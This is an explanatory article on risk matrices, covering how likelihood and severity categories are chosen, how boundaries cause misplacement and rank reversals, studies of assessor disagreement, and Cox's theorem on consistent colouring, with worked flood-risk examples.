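# Risk matrices: how their categories misplace risks, and how they are used for frontier AI

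## What is a risk matrix, and what does its designer have to decide?

A risk matrix is a table that rates a risk by how likely a harmful outcome is and how severe the harm would be if it happened. Many sources call severity "consequence" or "impact". The table has one axis for likelihood and one for severity, and the designer divides each into a few intervals, or categories, such as "1% to 5%" or "10 to 100 deaths". Each cell combines a likelihood category with a severity category and has a rating, which can be a colour, a word or a number. Governments use risk matrices to rank national emergencies, and armed forces use them to decide which hazards in a weapon system they can accept. More recently, developers of advanced AI systems have included likelihood and severity categories in their safety frameworks.

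Suppose a council wants to rate the risk of flooding in a riverside town. Its assessor first picks the severity category that best fits the outcome, say 100 to 1,000 deaths, and then judges how likely that outcome is. The order matters because the likelihood must be for a flood of that severity. If a flood of any size has a 20% chance in the next five years and a flood that kills hundreds has a 2% chance, the assessor uses the 2%. The assessor then marks the cell where the severity and likelihood categories meet and reads off the rating, along with any decision rule the council has tied to it, such as which manager must respond and how soon.

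This procedure comes from IEC 31010, a catalogue of some forty risk assessment techniques that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2019 and that Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021) reproduces word for word. The responsible IEC committee still lists the 2019 edition in its online *Risk assessment standards*. The IEC describes the matrix as the most common way to report the magnitude of a risk but does not prescribe it. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the catalogue makes no recommendation on how well any technique works. The IEC left most rows of its sample scales blank so that organisations would have to write their own instead of copying them.

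The US Department of Defense prescribes a matrix in its standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012). The matrix has four severity categories and five probability levels, plus a sixth level, "Eliminated", for hazards that no longer exist. Programmes must use these unless they get formal approval for a tailored version. Each hazard gets a code, such as 1A for catastrophic and frequent, which determines which of four risk levels it falls into. A representative of the system's future users must formally agree before anyone may accept a risk in the top two levels. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* lists one later change to the standard, from September 2023.

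Organisations like risk matrices for practical reasons. A matrix is quick to use, which helps when a team must screen many risks and decide which to report to management. It also gives people a shared vocabulary and shows different kinds of harm in one picture. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) note in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* that some people use matrices only occasionally, because a regulation requires it and risk assessment is a small part of their job.

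Defenders also argue that nothing better is possible, because quantitative information is "scarce or nonexistent". Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, quotes that phrase but rejects the conclusion. He argues that experts who know enough to place an earthquake risk in a cell would do more good by helping to build a model of earthquakes and the damage they cause. His example depends on actuaries, engineers and geological records, which a small organisation may not have. But a matrix needs data too. The IEC text that Standards Malaysia adopted lists "some data" among the inputs, since a designer cannot set realistic scales without it.

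### The designer's choices

A designer can use any number of categories, though three, four or five per axis are the most common. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes a trade-off between coarse scales, which people find easier to judge, and scales with very many levels, which start to look continuous. An odd number of categories leaves a neutral one in the middle, while an even number forces people to choose between the lower and upper half of the scale.

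Convenience has played a large part in where the boundaries are set. In the Department of Defense's sample figures, "Probable" runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 and "Occasional" from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a factor of ten each. The next level down, "Remote", runs from one in a million to 1 in 1,000, a factor of a thousand. According to slides from a conference of the NDIA, an American defence industry association, the committee that set the numbers had too few levels to continue in steps of ten, so it skipped ahead. The one-in-a-million figure came from munitions work, where it "seemed 'unapproachable'". Two hazards can therefore both count as "Remote" even if one is almost a thousand times as likely as the other.

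The designer can space the boundaries between levels at equal distances or at equal ratios. For a range of 0 to 100 and five levels, Krisper gives an equal version, in which each level is 20 wide, and a logarithmic version, in which the levels end at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. If the range is a probability in per cent, the equal version puts risks of 0.05% and 15% in the same category, so it is useless for rare disasters. According to Sutherland and colleagues, nearly all matrices have axes with unequal steps. The IEC advises that each point on both scales should generally be an order of magnitude above the last.

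Labels may be words, numbers or letters. Words cause trouble because they are used inconsistently, as in descriptions of the British government's register of national emergencies. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a likelihood of 5% to 25% as "High", while Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the wording for the same band as "highly unlikely". Both are defensible, since 15% is high for a national catastrophe and low for most other things. The order of the severity words also varies. In the guide, "Minor" is the lowest category and "Limited" is the next one up, but Sutherland and colleagues took a scale from elsewhere in the same government that puts "limited" below "minor".

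Numbering the categories 1 to 5 avoids that confusion but makes the steps between them look equal, even when each likelihood is five times the one before. Labels of 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 would show this growth, and Sutherland and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether such labels help readers.

The designer then has to rate the cells. One way is to assign each cell a rating directly, as the Department of Defense does. Leaving aside "Eliminated", its matrix has twenty cells, of which five are High, four Serious, eight Medium and three Low. Wall finds that designers more often number the categories and multiply the two numbers. He also reproduces a US Army matrix that weights likelihood by 0.4 and severity by 0.6, and says that nobody has explained these weights. Wall writes the Army's rule as a product, but the scores in the matrix are weighted sums: likelihood 5 and severity 1 give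 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, also adds category numbers. With any formula, the designer must still decide at which scores green turns to yellow and yellow to red. Krisper observes that these thresholds are often arbitrary and chosen mainly for simplicity.

The designer also has to decide how each scale ends. A category with no outer limit can hold risks of very different sizes. The top severity category in MIL-STD-882E starts at a single death or a loss of $10 million, so it includes both an accident that kills one person and an accident that kills a thousand. The top likelihood category in the British register starts at only 25% because, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, all the risks in the assessment are fairly unlikely. The bottom category is everything below 0.2%, and how far down it reaches depends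 on which risks the government includes at all. A document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes an earlier method in which the floor for most risks was about 1 in 100,000 in the next year, or roughly 0.005% over five years. With that floor, the bottom category would span a factor of forty, while each of the three categories above it spans a factor of five.

The IEC also warns that if an organisation would tolerate its worst outcome at some very small likelihood, the lowest likelihood category has to be that small. Otherwise every activity that could lead to that outcome comes out as intolerable, and no precaution can change its rating.

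### Kinds of scale

A matrix is qualitative when words alone define its categories, and quantitative when both axes have numerical boundaries. Sutherland and colleagues call the British register semi-qualitative because its likelihood categories are ranges of probability, while its impact scale only ranks impacts. The similar term "semi-quantitative" usually means assigning numbers to categories and calculating with them.

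A basic objection to such calculations is that category numbers are ordinal. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the operations that make sense on them. An ordinal scale gives only order, like the finishing places in a race, where the runner who came second did not take twice as long as the winner. On a ratio scale, such as weight or probability, multiplication and division also make sense. Krisper argues that nobody would multiply the words "high" and "moderate", but once the words are replaced by 3 and 2, people write down 6 without asking what it measures. The objection applies fully to products. It is weaker for sums when the boundaries on both axes rise by equal ratios, because a category number is then roughly a logarithm of the quantity behind it, and adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the quantities.

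### An example matrix

The matrix below is an illustration. Its likelihood scale is the one Sutherland and colleagues took from the British register, and the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July 2026, keeps the same five bands. The severity scale is invented, and its categories rise by factors of ten in deaths to make the arithmetic easy. The real register covers seven kinds of impact, and its "moderate" category extends to about 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine, while the middle category below extends to 1,000. The number in each cell is the score, which is the likelihood category number multiplied by the severity category number.

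| Likelihood | Severity 1: 1 to 10 deaths | Severity 2: 10 to 100 | Severity 3: 100 to 1,000 | Severity 4: 1,000 to 10,000 | Severity 5: 10,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: above 25% | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 4: 5 to 25% | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3: 1 to 5% | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 2: 0.2 to 1% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1: below 0.2% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A value exactly on a boundary goes into the higher category. All likelihoods refer to one period of time. In the real register, however, the UK Government judges accidents and natural hazards over five years and malicious attacks over two, and plots both in the same grid. The 25 cells yield only 14 different scores. The severity scale has a lower and an upper limit, so a catastrophe with more than 100,000 deaths has no cell. To include such events, a designer would have to add a category or remove the upper limit of the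 top one.

### Expected loss

Checking these scores requires an independent measure of a risk's size, usually expected loss, which is likelihood multiplied by severity. A 3% chance of 200 deaths has an expected loss of 0.03 × 200 = 6 deaths, as does a 30% chance of 20 deaths. If p is the likelihood and s is the severity, all risks with the same expected loss k satisfy p × s = k. On linear axes, the curve p = k/s is a hyperbola, which drops steeply at first and then flattens out. Taking logarithms gives log p = log k − log s, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with likelihood falling tenfold for every tenfold increase in severity.

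In the example matrix these lines do not run neatly from corner to corner of the cells. Each severity category spans a factor of ten and each inner likelihood category only a factor of five, so a risk that moves up one category in severity has to fall by about 1.4 categories in likelihood to keep the same expected loss. The scores follow the lines loosely. Each of these four risks has an expected loss of 6 deaths:

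| Likelihood | Deaths | Category numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 5 × 2 | 10 |
| 3% | 200 | 3 × 3 | 9 |
| 0.3% | 2,000 | 2 × 4 | 8 |
| 0.03% | 20,000 | 1 × 5 | 5 |

The rarest and deadliest risk gets half the score of the most frequent one. The risk analyst Anthony Cox has argued that no way of rating the cells removes every such conflict.

Expected loss is itself a convention. It treats a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths as equal to the certain loss of 100 people, and many decision makers would not. Wall holds that the size of a risk depends on how strongly the decision maker wants to avoid the outcome, which neither axis measures, and the IEC allows designers to give severity extra weight. A rating that departs from expected loss on purpose is therefore a policy that people can debate. The example matrix follows no such policy, and it scores the rare catastrophe lower than expected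 loss would suggest only because the score is the product of two category numbers.

### Where errors come from

A rating can be wrong because of the grid, the people who place risks in it, or the rule that rates the cells.

The grid loses information even when assessors know the exact likelihood and severity. The central cell of the example matrix includes both a 1% chance of 100 deaths and an almost 5% chance of almost 1,000 deaths. Expected deaths within the cell range from 1 to nearly 50, but every risk in it scores 9. Risk analysts call this range compression. An assessor who thinks a likelihood lies somewhere between 0.5% and 3% also has to choose one row, and the matrix doesn't record that uncertainty.

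People also make errors when they use a matrix. They may put a risk in a category other than the one its true value falls in (a misplacement), and they may favour the middle categories over the outer ones regardless of the facts (a centring bias). Wall distinguishes a bad estimate from a misread label. An expert can estimate a probability correctly and still choose the wrong row if a row is labelled "unlikely" and nobody has set its limits. According to the IEC text in Standards Malaysia's edition, different people often rate the same risk very differently.

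The rule can rate risks wrongly even when they are placed correctly on both axes, as it does with the four risks of equal expected loss. Its worst failure is rank reversal, in which the smaller of two risks gets the higher rating.

These errors need different remedies. Training assessors does not make the cells narrower, and a finer grid does not help an assessor who cannot tell 0.5% from 2%. The errors are also easy to confuse. Suppose two assessors agree that a flood would kill 200 people, but one puts its likelihood at 4.8% and the other at 5.2%. Their scores are 9 and 12. They appear to disagree by a third because a boundary at 5% lies between their nearly identical estimates.

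## What happens to risks that lie near a category boundary?

Suppose the council knows the exact likelihood and severity of two floods. One has a 4.9% chance of killing 95 people, an expected loss of 4.7 deaths. The other has a 5.1% chance of killing 105, an expected loss of 5.4. In the example matrix, the smaller flood is in likelihood category 3 and severity category 2, so it scores 3 × 2 = 6. The larger flood is just over the boundary on both axes, so it scores 4 × 3 = 12. Its expected loss is 15% higher, but its score is twice as high, even though both floods are in the correct categories.

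The relative size of such a jump depends on where in the matrix it happens. A 0.19% chance of 9 deaths scores 1, and a 0.21% chance of 11 deaths scores 4, which is four times as much. At the high end, a 24% chance of 9,500 deaths scores 16, and a 26% chance of 10,500 deaths scores 25, which is only 56% more. The difference comes entirely from the numbering, because the score is the likelihood category multiplied by the severity category. Moving from category 1 to 2 doubles one of those numbers, while moving from 4 to 5 raises it by a quarter.

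Conversely, risks in the same cell get the same score even if one is almost 50 times as large as the other. The sample categories in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* span a factor of ten on both axes, so risks in one cell can differ by a factor of 100. Different cells can also share a score, which compresses the range further. In the example matrix, a score of 12 covers expected losses from 5 to almost 500 deaths, and a score of 4 covers losses from almost 20 deaths down to 0.02 and below. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, lists this range compression among the limitations of matrices and estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare perhaps less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

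Because scores jump at category boundaries but stay the same within categories, they distort the apparent value of precautions. A flood barrier that turns a 4.9% chance of 950 deaths into a 1.1% chance of 110 cuts the expected loss from 47 deaths to 1.2, but the score stays at 9. A few sandbags that turn the 5.1% flood above into the 4.9% flood halve the score, but save less than one expected death. Cox concludes that the categories of a matrix cannot be used to divide money efficiently between precautions.

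### Estimation error

Assessors can only estimate the likelihood of a flood. For rare events, the error in an estimate is more naturally described as a ratio than as a fixed amount. For example, the estimate may be double or half the true value. On a logarithmic scale, a given ratio is always the same distance, measured in decades. A decade is a factor of ten, so a factor of two is about 0.3 decades.

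Suppose the true value lies a distance d below a boundary, and the error in the estimated logarithm is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s (no longer severity here). The estimate crosses the boundary if the error is larger than d, which has probability Φ(−d/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 50% for a value at the boundary, 16% for a value one standard deviation below it, and about 2% at two standard deviations.

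If s = 0.3, roughly two thirds of estimates are within a factor of two of the truth. A true likelihood of 4% is 0.097 decades below the 5% boundary, so the assessor has a Φ(−0.097/0.3) = 37% chance of placing the risk above that boundary. Misplacement is least likely at the logarithmic middle of the 1% to 5% row, about 2.2%, which is 0.35 decades from either boundary. Even there, the assessor has a 12% chance of placing the risk too high and a 12% chance of placing it too low.

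The average over a whole category follows from a simple argument. Suppose an estimate is too high by some amount e. It ends up in the wrong category if the true value lies within e of the upper boundary. If true values are spread evenly over a category of width w, this is the case for a share e/w of them. Errors in the other direction do the same at the lower boundary. The share of risks that assessors misplace is therefore the average absolute error divided by the width of the category. For a normal distribution the average absolute error is s√(2/π), or about 0.80 s, so

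misplaced share ≈ 0.80 s/w.

Averaging the crossing probabilities gives the same result. With one boundary at each end of the category, the average is (2/w) times the integral of Φ(−u/s) over distances u from 0 to w. When s is much smaller than w, the integral is close to s/√(2π), so the average is about 0.80 s/w. For larger s, this formula gives too high a figure because it keeps rising with s, while the share of risks misplaced cannot exceed 100%.

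In the example matrix, w is log 5 ≈ 0.70 decades for the inner likelihood categories and 1 decade for severity. With s = 0.3 on both axes, assessors misplace 34% of risks on likelihood and 24% on severity. The chance of getting both right is 0.66 × 0.76, or about 50%, so about half of risks land in the wrong cell. The table shows how this changes with the size of the error. Its last row uses the exact integral, since the approximation would give 57% for likelihood.

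| Standard deviation of the error, in decades | As a factor | Wrong likelihood category | Wrong severity category | Wrong cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 11% | 8% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 23% | 16% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 34% | 24% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 52% | 39% | 71% |

The factor of two is an illustration. The calculation also assumes that true values are spread evenly on the logarithmic scale. If many risks cluster near a boundary, the share is larger. Finally, the calculation assumes a middle category, which has a boundary on each side. An outer category of the same width has only one boundary to cross, so the share is about half as large.

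Errors on the two axes may not be independent either, since an assessor who finds a hazard frightening may overstate both its likelihood and its severity. But even if the two errors are always identical, the share of risks in the wrong cell falls only from 50% to 45%. Bias matters more than this correlation, because an assessor who always doubles the true likelihood misplaces 43% of risks on that axis, even with no random error.

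### Straddling cases

Most assessors have a range in mind rather than a single number. With s = 0.3, a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value spans a factor of almost ten, for example from 0.7% to 7%. No inner likelihood category in the example matrix is wide enough to hold such a range, and this example touches three of them. A range this wide fits into a severity category only if it lies almost exactly in the middle. At this level of uncertainty, ranges therefore normally straddle a category boundary.

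The assessor must still find the risk a "home" in one cell, as Wall puts it. The reader then can't see the range. Krisper points out that precision is lost too, because the reader sees "1% to 5%" even if the estimate was much narrower.

People who agree on the range of a risk's likelihood can still put the risk in different categories. Suppose two assessors think a flood with 200 deaths has a likelihood between 0.3% and 3%. One takes the ordinary midpoint, 1.65%, and scores the flood 9. The other takes the midpoint on the logarithmic scale, 0.95%, and scores it 6. Both methods are reasonable, and few matrices come with instructions on which to use.

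Two assessors will also usually have slightly different estimates. If each works independently with s = 0.3, the difference between their estimates has a standard deviation of s√2, and the same argument as before gives the chance that a boundary lies between them. They choose different likelihood categories 46% of the time and different severity categories 34% of the time. They agree on the cell only 36% of the time. Even if their estimates differ by only 10% on each axis, they choose different cells about one time in ten.

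Someone who sees only the categories cannot tell how serious such a disagreement is, because likelihoods of 1.1% and 24% are also one category apart.

### How well assessors agree in practice

In several studies, many assessors rated the same risks. For *Are We Objective?*, Kosovac, Davidson and Malano (2019) surveyed 77 professionals at four water authorities in Melbourne. All of them had decision-making authority over water projects and had done risk assessments before. They used their employer's procedure to rate seven fictional projects, which ranged from replacing a pipe along a busy road to treating drinking water with radiation. Likelihood and consequence each had five levels, and the score was their product. One authority used scores up to 10, which the researchers scaled up to match the rest.

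Every project received at least one score of 2 or lower and at least one of 20 or higher. The range within one standard deviation of the mean was about 3 to 10 for the pipe replacement, a routine job, and 7 to 20 for a plan to turn recycled water into drinking water. Differences between employers do not account for this spread, since scores for a new pump station ran from 4 to 18 within a single authority. The boundary between medium and high is also unclear, because a score of 10 is medium in the matrix that Kosovac and colleagues print but high in their list of score ranges.

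This is more scatter than small errors near boundaries would produce. The researchers took the square roots of the scores, and the standard deviations of these for the seven projects lie between 0.7 and 1.0. Factor-of-two errors in estimating risks in the central cell of the example matrix would give a standard deviation of about 0.4 on the same scale. The comparison is rough because the authorities' categories may be wider or narrower than those in the example, but it suggests that participants disagreed about more than where a boundary lay.

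One likely reason is that the participants were imagining different things. In *How subjective is technical risk assessment?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work by the safety researchers David Provan and Drew Rae, Rae reports that the project descriptions were only a couple of paragraphs long. Participants also had to give each project a single number, so for the pipe replacement, one person may have thought mainly of the traffic and another of the excavation. Rae still considers the participants well chosen because they use the method at work.

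Carvalho and Melo, in *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment*, gave their assessors much more information. They used pictures and videos to describe six risks in an airbag factory, such as noise, falls and being hit by a fork-lift truck. Then 44 analysts rated each risk with two simple matrices and two methods that add factors such as exposure. Carvalho and Melo measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the final risk level, alpha between analysts was below 0.3. Experience and expertise made no relevant difference.

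Five months later, 39 of the analysts repeated the task. Their agreement with their own earlier ratings was better, with alpha between 0.2 and 0.6, but still low by the researchers' standard, which treats 0.6 as the minimum acceptable. This result is the most informative about the effect of boundaries because the analyst and the information were the same both times, and an analyst who is unsure between two categories can easily choose differently on another day.

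Agreement was somewhat better for severity than for likelihood. With the two simple matrices, more than 80% of the severity ratings were the same for each of three of the six risks. Alpha for severity was still only between 0.25 and 0.5, which is possible because alpha counts agreement for little when nearly everyone uses the same category. Carvalho and Melo think clearer descriptions of the severity levels helped.

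Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, found that assessors' ratings of hazards in public leisure activities still varied widely after lengthy reflection and learning. They attribute this to differences in worldviews and beliefs that assessors seldom state. If they are right, part of the disagreement is about what counts as a serious risk, and better estimates would not remove that part.

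These studies measure disagreement rather than misplacement, because nobody knows the correct cell for a risk at a fictional pump station. But if two people put the same risk in different cells, at least one of them has misplaced it. The Melbourne and airbag studies also recorded only the categories people chose, without the numerical estimates behind them, so we can't tell whether people who chose different categories had similar estimates on either side of a boundary or very different ones.

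### Does an error of one category matter?

With s = 0.3, almost all misplaced risks are at most one category off on each axis. On likelihood, about 0.3% of risks end up two or more categories away. A defender of matrices can therefore reply that such errors matter only when they change what somebody does. Talbot (2018), writing as a practitioner, lists robust discussion among the benefits of a matrix and thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. On The Safety of Work, Provan suggests that a matrix might need only two cells, one for risks that require more action and one for those that don't. Rae is willing to defend this, but he expects people to ask how to tell the two apart and what to do with the cases in between, and these questions soon bring back high, medium and low.

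Many organisations attach actions to ratings. In East London NHS Foundation Trust's *Appendix 6 risk grading matrix* (2022), the score determines which level of the organisation manages a risk. Aberystwyth University's *Risk Assessment Template* (2016) requires improvements within a set time for scores of 8 to 12 and an immediate stop for scores of 20 to 25. Kosovac and colleagues report that a project in Melbourne can lose its funding because of a high rating.

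The reply is correct for about half of the errors. The Business Services Organisation (2026), a health-service body in Northern Ireland, publishes a five-by-five matrix with the same scores as the example matrix. It grades scores of 1 to 3 as low, 4 to 6 as moderate, 8 to 12 as high and 15 to 25 as extreme. The matrix has 40 pairs of neighbouring cells, and the two cells have different grades in 20 of them, so half of the possible one-category errors change the grade. For risks in the central cell, with s = 0.3, assessors choose the wrong cell half the time and the wrong grade a quarter of the time.

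The matrix does better if only one decision depends on it. If the council acts on every risk that scores 8 or more and ignores the rest, only 8 of the 40 pairs of neighbouring cells lie on opposite sides of the threshold. A risk that belongs in the cell with a score of 16 then still gets the right decision after any one-category error. But a risk that belongs in the central cell is next to the threshold and still has a 23% chance of getting the wrong decision.

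The defender can also argue that errors near a boundary do little harm when the boundary lies where the council is nearly indifferent about acting, because the risks on either side are almost the same. This is true, but it mostly doesn't apply to the example matrix, at least if the council cares about expected loss. Along the line between scores of 6 or less and scores of 8 or more, the expected loss varies from 0.5 to 200 deaths, so an error could be trivial or could leave a major catastrophe without any precautions, depending on where along the line the risk lies. This variation also makes rank reversals possible.

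Even a small error in the rating can have large consequences if the rules attached to it are strict. The car industry's ISO 26262 adds the category numbers for severity, exposure and controllability and converts the sum into a safety class from A to D, with a residual class for everything below A. From A upwards, each sum has its own class, so any one-category error changes the class. Krisper reports that moving a borderline case from D to C halves the development effort. The boundary can also be hard to find. One exposure level covers situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year" and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more, so it is unclear where a situation that arises six times a year belongs.

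Whether the council can tolerate these errors also depends on what its decision makers see. If they have the estimates, they can notice that a flood is close to a boundary and look at it again. But people often use ratings to avoid examining each risk. Rae describes a meeting about ten projects where the participants want to rely on a colleague's "high" rather than assess every project themselves. With only the rating, they could not distinguish a likelihood of 5.1% from one of 24%.

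## Can the cells be rated so that the order of risks comes out right?

In the example matrix, a flood with a 1.2% chance of killing 120 people scores 3 × 3 = 9, and one with a 24% chance of killing 95 scores 4 × 2 = 8. Their expected losses are 1.4 and 22.8 deaths, so the flood with the higher score has about one sixteenth the expected loss of the other. The order can also be wrong when the scores are further apart. A 0.19% chance of 95,000 deaths scores 5 and a 5.1% chance of 1,100 deaths scores 16, but the expected losses are 180 and 56 deaths.

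Multiplying category numbers produces rank reversals, but so does any other rule that gives the cells at least two different ratings. For example, the central cell scores 9 and its neighbour with lower severity scores 6. A 4.9% chance of 99 deaths belongs in the neighbour, and a 1.1% chance of 101 deaths belongs in the central cell. The severities are almost equal, but the first risk is more than four times as likely, so it has the larger expected loss and the lower score. A similar pair of risks exists at any shared edge where the rating changes. Every matrix with at least two ratings has such an edge, because one can get from any cell to any other by crossing edges. Replacing expected loss with another measure of risk doesn't help if that measure also rises whenever likelihood or severity rises.

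A designer can therefore only choose which reversals to allow. In 2008, Cox asked what properties a matrix needs to at least separate the largest risks from the smallest.

### Cox's three conditions

Cox colours the cells with the highest rating red, those with the lowest rating green, and the rest in one or more intermediate colours. Likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1 on linear axes, and the size of a risk is their product. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the paper's argument for project managers and sketches the proofs.

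Weak consistency requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell. It doesn't restrict the intermediate colours. Cox derives two lemmas from it. The first is that no red cell can share an edge with a green cell, because near the edge some green risks would be larger than some red ones. The second is that no red cell can lie in the left column or the bottom row, where severity or likelihood is lowest. Both axes start at zero, so every cell in that column or row contains risks of almost no size, which are smaller than some of the risks in the green cell in the lower left corner. A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours, because with only two, a red cell and a green cell would have to share an edge somewhere.

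Betweenness requires that any line from a green cell to a red one, along which likelihood and severity both increase, passes through at least one intermediate cell. Otherwise, green and red cells could touch at a corner, and a tiny increase in both quantities could move a risk from the lowest rating to the highest. No two-by-two matrix satisfies betweenness, because its lower left and upper right cells touch at the center.

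Consistent colouring is based on the principle that equal risks should have the same colour. A grid cannot achieve this for all risks, because curves of equal risk slope downwards while the edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical. Cox therefore requires it only for the extreme colours, red and green. A cell is red if it contains risks at least as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in any green cell. A cell is green if it contains risks at least as small as those in other green cells and none as large as those in any red cell. A cell may have an intermediate colour only if it lies between a red and a green cell, or if it contains some risks larger than those in some red cells and others smaller than those in some green cells.

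Cox's theorem states that in a matrix that meets all three conditions, every cell in the left column and bottom row is green, and no cell in the second column or second row is red. The second part follows easily from the first, because each cell in the second column and row shares an edge with a green cell. The first part takes longer to prove. Cells in the left column and bottom row cannot be red, and Cox uses betweenness and consistent colouring to rule out the intermediate colours.

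With three colours, this leaves one possible colouring for a three-by-three matrix: five green cells, a red cell in the upper right corner and three yellow cells. A four-by-four matrix also has only one:

| Likelihood | Severity 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | green | yellow | red | red |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | green | yellow | red | red |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | green | yellow | yellow | yellow |
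| 0 to 0.25 | green | green | green | green |

A five-by-five matrix with equal steps has nine green cells along its left and bottom edges, which contain risks of up to 0.2. Only eight cells lie wholly above 0.2, so at most eight can be red.

Even these colourings allow reversals between yellow and the other colours. In the four-by-four matrix, a risk with likelihood 0.49 and severity 0.99 is yellow and has a size of 0.49, while a risk with 0.51 on both axes is red and has a size of 0.26. A yellow risk with 0.26 on both axes is also less than a third as large as a green one with likelihood 0.24 and severity 0.99. Yellow in Cox's scheme is a buffer between red and green, and the conditions do not support reading it as "medium risk".

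### Applying the conditions to the example matrix

The lemma about shared edges holds on any axes, linear or logarithmic, and for any measure of risk that rises with both likelihood and severity. The rest of the theorem also requires axes that start at zero and a measure that is zero whenever likelihood or severity is zero, as their product is. The exact colourings also depend on dividing the axes into equal steps.

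The severity axis of the example matrix starts at one death, and its steps are far from equal on a linear scale. The table gives each cell's range of expected deaths and its colour. A cell is green if all its risks are below three expected deaths, red if all are above three, and yellow if it contains risks on both sides.

| Likelihood | 1 to 10 deaths | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
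|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 25% | 0.25–10 yellow | 2.5–100 yellow | 25–1,000 red | 250–10,000 red | 2,500–100,000 red |
| 5 to 25% | 0.05–2.5 green | 0.5–25 yellow | 5–250 red | 50–2,500 red | 500–25,000 red |
| 1 to 5% | 0.01–0.5 green | 0.1–5 yellow | 1–50 yellow | 10–500 red | 100–5,000 red |
| 0.2 to 1% | 0.002–0.1 green | 0.02–1 green | 0.2–10 yellow | 2–100 yellow | 20–1,000 red |
| below 0.2% | 0–0.02 green | 0–0.2 green | 0–2 green | 0–20 yellow | 0–200 yellow |

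This colouring satisfies weak consistency, because every red risk is larger than every green one, and betweenness, because no red cell touches a green cell, even at a corner. But it does not follow the pattern of Cox's theorem, which would make the whole bottom row green. A council that applied that pattern to this matrix would give its lowest rating to a 0.19% chance of 95,000 deaths.

The Business Services Organisation's grades also do fairly well at the extremes. In the example matrix, "low" (1 to 3) covers risks of up to 2 expected deaths and "extreme" (15 to 25) covers risks from 25 upwards, so these two grades never overlap. The grades between them are much less reliable. A 5.1% chance of 11 deaths (0.6 expected deaths) is "high", while a 0.19% chance of 950 deaths (1.8 expected deaths) is "low". The 0.19% chance of 95,000 deaths is only "moderate", although its expected loss is more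 than six times that of the smallest "extreme" risks.

### Comparing random pairs

If only the top and bottom ratings can be relied on, a matrix can rank few pairs of risks. This is why Cox put the share of unambiguous comparisons at perhaps less than 10%. The Business Services Organisation's grades give a similar share. If hazards fall into all 25 cells of the example matrix equally often, the chance that a pair consists of one "low" and one "extreme" risk is 2 × 5/25 × 6/25 = 9.6%. In every other pair, the risks share a grade or have grades that overlap.

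The estimate depends on the matrix and on the hazards. If likelihood and severity are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, two risks drawn at random have a 12% chance of being one red and one green under Cox's three-by-three colouring, and a 22% chance under the four-by-four one. "Unambiguous" is also a strict standard. Many of the remaining pairs are ordered correctly, but a reader who sees only the grades cannot tell which ones.

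The figures get worse when more severe hazards are less likely. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect this negative correlation in many, if not most, uses of a matrix, because organisations have worked hardest to make the worst hazards rare. They describe an example that Cox constructed to show the effect, using a two-by-two matrix that rates a risk as low if its likelihood and severity are both low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. In the example, likelihood equals a constant z minus severity.

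Suppose z is 0.75, so that each risk's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, and both axes divide at 0.5. No risk is then high on both axes, so every risk rates as either low or medium. The low risks are those with a severity between 0.25 and 0.5. Their size ranges from 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 at the ends of that range to 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.141 in the middle. All other risks rate as medium and are smaller than 0.125. For example, a risk with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 rates as medium, but its size is only 0.035. Every low risk is therefore larger than every medium one.

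If severities are uniform between 0 and 0.75, a third of the risks are low and two thirds are medium. The matrix gives different ratings to 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 44% of pairs and puts all of these in the wrong order. Someone who follows the matrix and tosses a coin when ratings are equal ranks 28% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for someone who always tosses a coin. This is why Cox concludes that matrices can be "worse than useless".

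A negative correlation alone does not produce this result. It comes from a particular straight line on linear axes, and the middle of that line, where the risks are largest, happens to fall in the cell with the lowest rating. Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the same failure in real data on twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood in Canada. The correlation between likelihood and severity was −0.81 on logarithmic scales. They placed the infections in a matrix with logarithmic categories and found no reversal between its colours, though the low category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000.

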